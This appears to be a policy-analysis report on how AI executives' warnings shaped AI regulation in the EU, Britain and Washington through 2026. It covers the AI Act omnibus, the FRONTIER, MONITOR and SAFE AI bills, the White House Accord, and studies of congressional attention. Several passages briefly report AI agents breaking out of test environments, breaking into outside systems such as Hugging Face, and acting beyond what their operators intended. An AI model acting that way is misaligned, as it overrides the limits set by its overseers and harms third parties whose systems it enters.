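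The Commission had used similar language before the speech. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) quotes the AI Continent plan of April 2025, in which the Commission said it expected the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The Commission also wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, and Shrishak and Birhane count the electricity, water and public money this would use as downsides of believing the industry. They show convincingly that the Commission had included the industry's forecasts in its plans. It is less clear that the plans depended on those forecasts, since a government worried about relying on American cloud companies would want more data centres anyway.

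### What the EU delayed, and what it kept

Nine days after the scientists' letter, the Commission proposed delaying and simplifying parts of the AI Act in a package called the digital omnibus. Officials had been preparing it for months. The European Parliament gave its final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

The largest change is to the high-risk rules. Developers and users of AI for purposes such as hiring, education and credit now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. The deadline for some other high-risk systems is August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The omnibus also simplifies some duties for smaller organisations. It is stricter than the original Act in one respect, a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people or child sexual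 abuse material. The ban starts in December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act*).

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU had postponed the high-risk duties without fixing them.

The EU did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, a date legislators had set in the 2024 Act. The regulators looked prompt because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their models' break-ins shortly before. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office to monitor companies. The Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, fine the company or cut off its access to the European market.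 The systemic risks it lists include cyberattacks, biological incidents and "loss of control".

The EU delayed its rules on present harms, such as unfair hiring software, but kept to schedule with its rules on the dangers executives had been warning about. This is roughly what one would expect if Kayser-Bril is right that the industry talks about extinction to make discrimination and deepfakes seem minor, much as tobacco companies once called for more research to delay regulation.

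Pressure from business and late technical standards probably explain the delay to the high-risk rules better than a diversion of attention to frontier AI does. The high-risk rules apply to a great many banks, employers, hospitals and software firms, which had asked for relief, while the strictest general-purpose rules apply to a handful of companies, most of them American. Supporters of the omnibus talked about burdens and competitiveness, and companies were still waiting for the standards they needed in order to comply. In July 2025 more than forty European chief executives, including the heads of Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in both sets of rules, but they got a delay only in the high-risk rules. If warnings about frontier AI played a part, they probably made the general-purpose rules harder to postpone, which would have kept regulatory pressure on the companies those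 rules cover rather than diverting it.

It is unclear whether the Commission will use its powers. Bengio, Russell and several members of the European Parliament signed an open letter urging it to use them fully against models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. The signatories probably doubted that the Commission would be strict without such pressure.

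### Britain's turn in 2023

In March 2023 the British government rejected a new AI law in a policy paper. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, would apply a few general principles to AI in their own fields. Ministers mostly discussed AI as a source of growth.

The British government's tone changed within three months. On 24 May, the day he threatened to leave the EU, Altman met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street with Amodei and Hassabis. The official account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. In early June Sunak announced that Britain would host a world summit on AI safety.

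Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, treats this change as a case of ideas shaping policy and finds that Britain shifted its approach in response to a perceived crisis, which people framed as a threat to humanity. She argues that the ability to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a form of power in its own right. By her account, how people described AI affected policy separately from anything AI had yet done.

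The case is good evidence that the framing mattered, but it is harder to tell whose framing it was. In March, an open letter signed by many academics had called for a pause in AI development. On 1 May, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began warning about AI in interviews. The government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models in April, a month before the executives came to Downing Street. The meeting may have raised the prime minister's interest, or he may have arranged it because he was already interested.

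The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including Britain, the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind, to do the testing.

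Sunak accepted the warning but still did not want a law. In a speech a week before the summit, he asked how anyone could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He treated this uncertainty as a reason to study AI first, whereas Amodei had presented it to American senators as a reason for compulsory tests. A claim that powerful AI is near can support either conclusion, and a government that has just ruled out legislation will find the case for study more convenient.

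### The bill that did not arrive

The Labour Party went further in its 2024 manifesto, promising binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won the election that July. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, the new government promised to "seek to establish" suitable legislation but did not name a bill. In early 2025, ministers delayed the bill, partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration, according to press reports at the time. They also renamed the testing body the AI Security Institute. In November 2026, Britain still had no law on frontier AI.

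By then ministers were talking about the danger more urgently than Sunak had. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament on 7 September that frontier models were advancing rapidly. He cited the institute's findings that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. He also cited reports over the summer from OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself of agents doing things their operators had not intended.

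The most lasting effect of the executives' 2023 claims may be that they helped create a public body that could measure what the executives had only asserted. Three years later, a British minister could warn Parliament without quoting a chief executive. The European Commission, by contrast, had nothing better than three executives' remarks when it was asked for evidence.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic urged British legislators to regulate AI, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), which relays a report in *Wired*. Meanwhile, a British intelligence chief was warning that people could use AI to create new biological weapons.

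That month the government offered measures short of a frontier AI law. It would consider amending a cybersecurity bill already in progress to better protect hospitals and utilities, including against AI that escapes human oversight. It would also look at ways to identify and report near misses. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Amending an existing bill is sensible in Kingdon's terms, because it needs no new place in the timetable. But a law about essential services is poorly suited to controlling how a company in San Francisco trains a model. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that the government could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

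The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The government cannot compel a company to hand over a model for testing, require it to report an incident or stop it from releasing something dangerous. The institute relies on companies' cooperation to do its work. The committee recommended new legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm, and saw "a window of opportunity" for an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

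The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law less than three weeks later. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reynolds feared such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models. He rejected it after a week in which both the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had warned about AI.

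Taken literally, Reynolds's claim is wrong, since the EU and California both have such a law. His worry about access is more reasonable. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain fewer than 70 million, so a company could leave Britain more easily. Altman's threat to leave Europe lasted only days, and OpenAI later accepted the EU's code of practice, but a smaller country may not want to test a similar threat. The institute also depends on voluntary access, which puts it in a difficult position. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

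The refusal is still somewhat odd, because two of the companies whose models Britain would least like to lose had asked British legislators for regulation eight weeks earlier. Perhaps Reynolds did not believe them, or expected them to dislike any actual bill, as OpenAI had in Brussels and Sacramento. He may also have been thinking of the US government, which had restricted the release of frontier models that summer and could do so again.

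### The five links in Europe and Britain

Executives drew more attention in London than in Brussels. The official statement from the Downing Street meeting mentioned the risk of extinction, and within weeks Britain was planning a summit. In the EU, officials and lobbyists were already arguing about general-purpose models in 2022, and ChatGPT did more than any speech to make the argument urgent.

*Uptake* is clearest in von der Leyen's speech, where the documents directly link the executives to her. The speech also shows why uptake shouldn't be equated with influence on regulation, since she repeated the claim in full but used it to ask for a flexible budget.

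The *venue* changed most in Britain, where responsibility for AI moved from scattered regulators to the prime minister's office and then to a new institute. The EU put its frontier AI rules under the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission also promotes European AI and wants far more data centres. The US Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it neglected regulation.

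Companies visibly affected the *content* of the EU's rules, mostly by softening it, first through OpenAI's white paper and then through the home governments of Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The idea that AI might escape human control entered the rules through the independent experts who drafted the code of practice. Bengio, who had no model to sell and had been warning about loss of control since 2023, chaired one of their groups.

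Britain's leaders embraced the warnings but have not *adopted* a frontier AI law, whereas the European Parliament passed one despite barely changing how it talked about AI. The EU already had a bill in progress, with committees, deadlines and negotiators who could add a chapter to it. Sunak had no bill to put forward when the Bletchley Park summit drew international attention.

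## Case history: Washington after executives called for a slowdown in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk responded favourably. Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December, even though the executives were asking for limits on their own companies, which should have made their warnings unusually persuasive. After spending 2025 trying to remove rules for AI, the Trump administration in 2026 forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, delayed an OpenAI launch and signed a voluntary safety agreement with six companies.

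### Mythos and the June interventions

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration was still trying to remove regulation that hindered the AI industry. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces this policy through the AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump's December order against state AI laws, and the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026. Amodei's January forecast had no visible effect on the March recommendations.

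In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to that announcement. Bullock found the shift clearest among Trump's officials, who had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months.

In early June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October article in Lawfare called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Like Biden in 2023, Trump relied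 on powers that Congress had granted for other purposes.

Amodei published his essay asking for a federal power to block unsafe releases in the same week that the government blocked a release by Anthropic. He wanted a law under which qualified outsiders would test models first, but the Commerce Department used a trade rule to block the release.

OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Altman called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI now needed something close to the licence Altman had proposed in 2023, but no statute set out what it had to show to win approval.

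Some senators disliked the arrangement too. In August they wrote to the administration that "many questions of implementation remain" and that a rigorous process needed a statute (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026, from the office of Sen. Gillibrand). They argued that clear rules would encourage companies and customers to build and use trusted American models. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

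In 2026, Anthropic made two kinds of claim to the same administration. The White House continued to oppose regulation after Amodei's forecast in January, but it set up reviews within about two months of Anthropic's April demonstration of Mythos, a model that threatened banks and infrastructure. Officials could check what Mythos did, and they had reason to fear that a rival country would soon have something similar. The order setting up the reviews came about a week before Amodei's June essay, so the essay cannot have prompted it. This is only one comparison, and Amodei asked for little in January, but it suggests that officials responded more to a capable model than to a predicted date.

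### Obernolte and Trahan's two bills

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would make large frontier developers publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan said the threats from AI "are here and growing by the day", a claim about the present that does not depend on executives' forecasts.

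Much of the federal draft came from California. It used the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 and the same casualty and damage figures to define a catastrophic risk. The executives' companies had heavily influenced SB 53, so their influence on the federal draft was partly indirect.

The draft would also have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Bullock considered the draft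 the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because of the preemption.

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the sponsors introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that fast for Congress on any subject. *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the sponsors had responded to critics of the June draft. The bill would bar states from adding rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but would leave other state laws on AI development in place. The ban had become narrower but possibly permanent, since the three-year limit does not appear in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

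The duties in the July bill depend on a company's size:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a report on the model when it deploys it, and report serious safety incidents.
- A company with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must also follow a published safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
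- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending must also hire a licensed private assessor, who can see its records at any time.

The assessor would judge whether the company had reduced a model's catastrophic risks enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh them. This is a strange test for companies that expect AI to transform the world, because the larger the benefits they predict, the more risk they can justify. The company would also hire its own assessor, which recalls Karpf's comparison with Enron's accountants. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), victims of a catastrophe could sue an assessor only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

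The bill's strongest provision would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and disobeying either could bring fines of up to $10 million a day. In return, companies would be assured that no federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way, including by using export controls again.

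Lawmakers proposed other bills the same week. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a package that included safety testing before release. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked in 2025 about AI doing its own research, introduced a bill requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Framework Podcast (2026) points out that the bill came days after the break-in at Hugging Face, one of several attacks by AI agents on outside systems that summer.

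On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. All of these bills had appeared by then, so the letter did not prompt them. It did put the word "pace" into the debate more than a month before Amodei's September essay did.

House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

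### The replies from Johnson, Trump and the Senate

In the second week of September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. By the weekend of 12 and 13 September, the chief executives appeared to agree that the industry needed regulation.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, responded on the Sunday in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). "We must heed their call, and we can't wait," he wrote of the experts and executives who had issued warnings. He particularly liked the suggestion of putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which was also the first step in Amodei's plan, and wanted a law requiring them at all companies. Schiff had heard about existential risk from Californian companies and workers for years, and he used the September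 warnings to press colleagues who he suspected had not been listening.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, took the executives' request as a reason for the government to do nothing. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said on 15 September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He said the companies should slow down if they wanted to. He also ruled out a moratorium, saying America would lose its "edge to China".

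Johnson's two arguments conflict. He accepted that a country loses ground to its rivals if it slows down alone, but he did not apply the same reasoning to companies. That reasoning is why executives want a rule that binds all of them. Still, his reply exposes a weakness in their request, because an executive who says the industry is going too fast can be asked why their own company doesn't slow down. Anthropic did not announce its training delay until the end of November.

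On 14 September, President Trump replied more harshly, calling the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links to the post, in which he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Durbin had also noticed in 2023 how unusual it was for executives to ask for regulation, which is a reason to believe them under the informed-warning account. But Trump thought the request made so little sense that there had to be a trick behind it. He also wrote that China's president had promised not to stand in AI's way, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

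Senate talks had started before the chief executives called for a slowdown. On 10 September, Gold expected senators to introduce a bipartisan bill as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Stan relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

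The companies that wanted regulation disagreed about the legislation under discussion in the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Gold and Wu, OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. Executives' agreement that there should be a law did not help senators decide which law to vote for.

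By 15 September, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was saying "we'll see if … it gets any traction" about the bill he was writing with Amy Klobuchar. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, was unsure of getting a bipartisan agreement. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was outside the talks and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the ban on state laws in 2025, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to take the lead on rules.

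Other senators wanted to go further or faster:

- **Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal** asked for a vote on their 2025 bill for federal risk evaluations. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to computer systems.
- **John Kennedy**, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a kill switch that companies would control. He told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them too.
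- **Bernie Sanders**, an independent from Vermont, proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department for AI, as Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on 23 September.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the three. The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the election. Solender notes that recent Congresses have passed big bipartisan laws mostly after crises, such as the pandemic. In September 2026 some members thought they were in a crisis, but the president and the speaker had publicly denied there was one.

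### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Johnson also said on 15 September that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. On 29 September, the executives met Trump, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman attended, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

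*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that companies agreed to guard against AI entering systems without permission, which had happened repeatedly that summer. At the same event, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

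Amodei had asked for slower progress, but the Accord did not limit the speed of AI development. Huang, who opposed a slowdown, could sign the same text as Amodei. The Accord is similar in substance to the voluntary commitments of 2023, with outside auditing as the main addition. Two weeks earlier, ARI and other groups, from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, had warned about this kind of result in a letter to Senate leaders. They wrote that voluntary promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

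On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors.

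Trump had moved from talk of a "hoax" to a safety agreement in 15 days. No election or court ruling came in between, and his allies had called the meeting in response to the industry's warnings. This is the best evidence from Washington that the executives' statements led the government to do something it would not otherwise have done. But the warnings did not change the kind of response Johnson and Trump favored. Johnson had said that companies could police themselves before he invited them, and the Accord let them do so.

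The Accord could become stricter. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. In early November Trump told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

### Anthropic's private draft and a lawsuit

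On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which allows a comparison between what the company says in public and what it asks for in private. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act first and the company would have to go to court afterwards, which matters a great deal when a dangerous model is about to be released.

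Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. After the criticism, the company told The Next Web that it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough". By his November essay, Amodei had moved towards the critics on both state laws and licences for testers.

The leak supports the capture account, because Anthropic's private request was milder than Amodei's public one in June. The company might also have thought that only a mild bill could pass a Republican Congress. Either way, critics then influenced Amodei. ARI's coalition had asked for a "strong floor" in September, and Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, called her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" eleven days before Amodei used nearly the same words in his November essay.

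On 12 November Public Citizen, which had signed ARI's letter, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to stop development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites statements by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

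Under Stone's account of blame, this is a predictable consequence of warning in public. The non-profits need to convince a judge only that the companies believed in a serious danger and continued anyway, not that Amodei is right about the future. But even a court that finds a business practice unfair would have to be bold to halt an entire line of research, and legislators have not defined safe development. The suit could also discourage warnings, because company lawyers will advise executives to say less if judges treat their statements as admissions.

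### Three bills in December

Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January. Jacobs, Don Beyer of Virginia and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed around the start of December. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act.

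*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three AI bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Private assessors with a federal licence | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
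| Release | Allowed, unless Commerce issues an emergency order | Allowed, unless the government blocks it | Needs approval in advance | Model must meet federal standards, and Commerce can block it |
| Speed of development | No limit | No limit | No limit | Regulator can set limits |
| Stronger state laws | Barred on the same subjects | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Republican sponsors | Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin | None | None | Maloy |

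MONITOR comes closest to the licensing Altman requested in 2023. Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. If so, the June interventions made licensing easier to propose, because a senator could now defend it as a more orderly version of what a Republican president was already doing.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally. Developers would be liable when their models did unintended things to third parties, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former AI Safety Institute, could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI research. In practice it could ban fully automated AI research.

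In July the employees asked for tools to pace AI, in September Amodei called for pacing, and by December a bill contained it. This is the clearest case in 2026 of an idea moving from the industry into legislation. The bill's evaluators would work for the government, which makes it stricter than Amodei's version and answers Karpf's question about who would pay them.

The bill's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its duties would begin 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in January 2027, those duties would start in July 2028. Amodei's warning about a catastrophic swarm of agents covered the period up to September 2027, so even if Congress accepted the warning and passed the bill, most of the duties would start ten months too late.

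State preemption disappeared from all three bills, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. The revised FRONTIER Act no longer has Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. In June, preemption had been what Republicans got in exchange for federal rules. A bill without it is more attractive to safety groups but less likely to get 60 Senate votes.

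### Warnings, incidents, votes and money

The sponsors mostly cited incidents as their reason for acting. Hawley and Blumenthal pointed to the swarms. Jacobs said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer mentioned both the incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Schiff was unusual in naming executives. Obernolte said that AI was progressing rapidly and regulation needed to keep up, but he did not attribute the idea to anyone (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

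As in the states, these public reasons may understate the executives' influence. But the timing also suggests that incidents prompted the July bills more than the executives' warnings did. The executives had been warning for three years, and the kill-switch bill appeared within days of the Hugging Face break-in.

In September, by contrast, employees and executives spoke out nearly two months after the break-in, and Solender reports that their warnings "breathed new life" into existing bills. Hawley and Blumenthal's had been pending for a year. This fits Kingdon's account, since advocates had kept proposals ready and used the alarm when it came. However, the warnings can't be fully separated from the incidents, because much of what the public knew about the incidents came from the companies and their staff, and the September statements kept the summer's events in the news.

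The midterms explain part of what happened next, because they made it worthwhile to write strong bills. Democrats, who had needed Johnson's permission for a floor vote, will now control the floor. Lieu had privately asked Democratic leaders for a select committee on AI if they won. The election did not prompt the bills themselves, since Schiff had said in September that he was working on more AI proposals, and the SAFE AI outline came out only 16 days after the vote. The Democrats' win may also explain why Trahan could drop preemption, though safety groups had been attacking it since June.

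The effect of money is harder to assess. ARI's advertisements ran before Trahan narrowed the preemption clause, so they may have contributed, but a lot of other criticism also preceded the change. The super PAC that OpenAI's president helps to fund supports preemption, yet by December none of the three leading bills would have overridden stronger state laws. This is only weak evidence against the view that industry money controls the agenda, because money is often more useful for stopping a bill than for writing one, and none of the three had yet faced a vote. Irwin, writing for Transformer, expects AI spending in the 2028 election to far exceed midterm spending, so members of Congress may be thinking about future opponents.

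Sponsors in both parties also say that voters want action. Moran argued in Transformer's series on the 2028 election that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards, and Trahan told Democrats not to wait until 2028. A poll for the same series found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. If the executives made the public worried, public opinion would be a route for their influence rather than a rival explanation, but the order of events in Washington can't show whether they did.

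### The five links in 2026

Attention to AI rose quickly after the September warnings, and members of Congress who had never worked together on AI began to do so. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, founded a caucus that aims to work on federal rules and give small AI companies a voice. Attention then shifted away from safety, and in the first week of December the angriest hearings on AI were about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China. Hashim expects more such hearings, with subpoenas, once Democrats take over.

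Politicians responded to the executives according to what they already wanted. Schiff repeated the executives' warning and their proposal for monitors. Johnson repeated only their willingness to slow down, and used it to argue against legislation. Trump rejected the warning but then adopted an agreement that would make sense only if there were a risk to guard against.

In 2026, the contest over AI regulation took place mainly in the executive branch, between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies. Trahan said her bill would put AI safety in Commerce, "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of inside the national security apparatus. Three weeks later, Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of his task force. Executives contributed to this choice by warning mostly about hacking and weapons, which governments handle in secret.

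Executives had more influence on the content of bills than in earlier years, and some of that influence now made the bills stricter. The SAFE AI Act includes both pacing and evaluators inside companies. But the terms that took effect were the Accord's, which were weaker and which the companies could accept without changing their plans much.

Congress has not adopted regulation. Democratic control of the House removes Speaker Johnson's power to block floor votes, but Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Only one Republican has sponsored any of the three December bills.

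## Counting words, bills and lobbying over time

A case history can follow one bill closely, but a researcher has to choose the bill and which speeches to quote. Studies that apply one rule to hundreds or millions of documents reduce this selection problem. They work best for measuring attention and uptake, because speeches and posts are plentiful and binding AI laws are few. However, most of the data come from before 2024, and hardly any study tracks executives separately from other people who talk about AI.

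### Early warnings and the federal agenda

Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking drew a lot of press coverage for their warnings about AI well before ChatGPT. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) provides a way to check whether the federal government noticed. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, read 63 documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in total, that the government had listed as its key AI strategy papers. Schiff labelled each relevant paragraph by the problems, solutions, framings and events it mentioned.

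The warnings from Musk and Hawking were "hardly present". The 63 documents referred 274 times to focusing events, defined broadly to include technical advances. Almost 96 per cent of these references were to developments such as breakthroughs, games like Go, military rivalry and industry's adoption of AI. Only 10 documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although newspapers had covered wrongful arrests based on facial recognition and fatal crashes of self-driving cars.

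Economic innovation appeared in 59 documents, ethics in 57 and geopolitics in 37. But innovation was the most frequent framing in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. The problem officials mentioned most was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits. Just over half of the solutions they mentioned were cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training for workers. This emphasis on AI's benefits resembles what Baumgartner and Jones call a wave of enthusiasm.

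This supports the small-effect account for those years, with some reservations. Agencies wrote most of the documents, and a defence department paper on how to use AI has little reason to cite Musk, even if its writers agreed with him. Schiff did all the labelling alone, so the labels were not checked against a second reader's. And the early warnings were generally not claims that powerful AI was near.

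### Who leads and who follows

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examines whether public discussion of AI influences Congress. It uses 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff sorted the posts and articles by keyword into three framings: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries.

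A time-series model tests whether one count helps predict another. Members of Congress posted about AI between six and seven times a week on average. Their attention tends to persist, so the model first predicts each week's count from earlier weeks, then adds the public's posts. If the predictions improve by more than chance would explain, the two series are connected in some way that their own past patterns don't account for.

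Schiff's simpler model compares two groups within the same week. The table shows how much congressional posts rise, relative to their average, in an unusually busy week for the public or the *Times* (one standard deviation more posts or articles).

| Framing | Busy week among the public | Busy week at the *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| All AI posts | 22% | 13% |
| Innovation | 20% | 18% |
| Ethics | 13%, could be chance | 14%, could be chance |
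| Competition | 4%, could be chance | 4%, could be chance |

The 22 per cent increase amounts to about three extra posts every two weeks from the whole of Congress. In the other direction, a busy week in Congress went with only 2 per cent more public posts, which Schiff takes as a sign that the public leads Congress.

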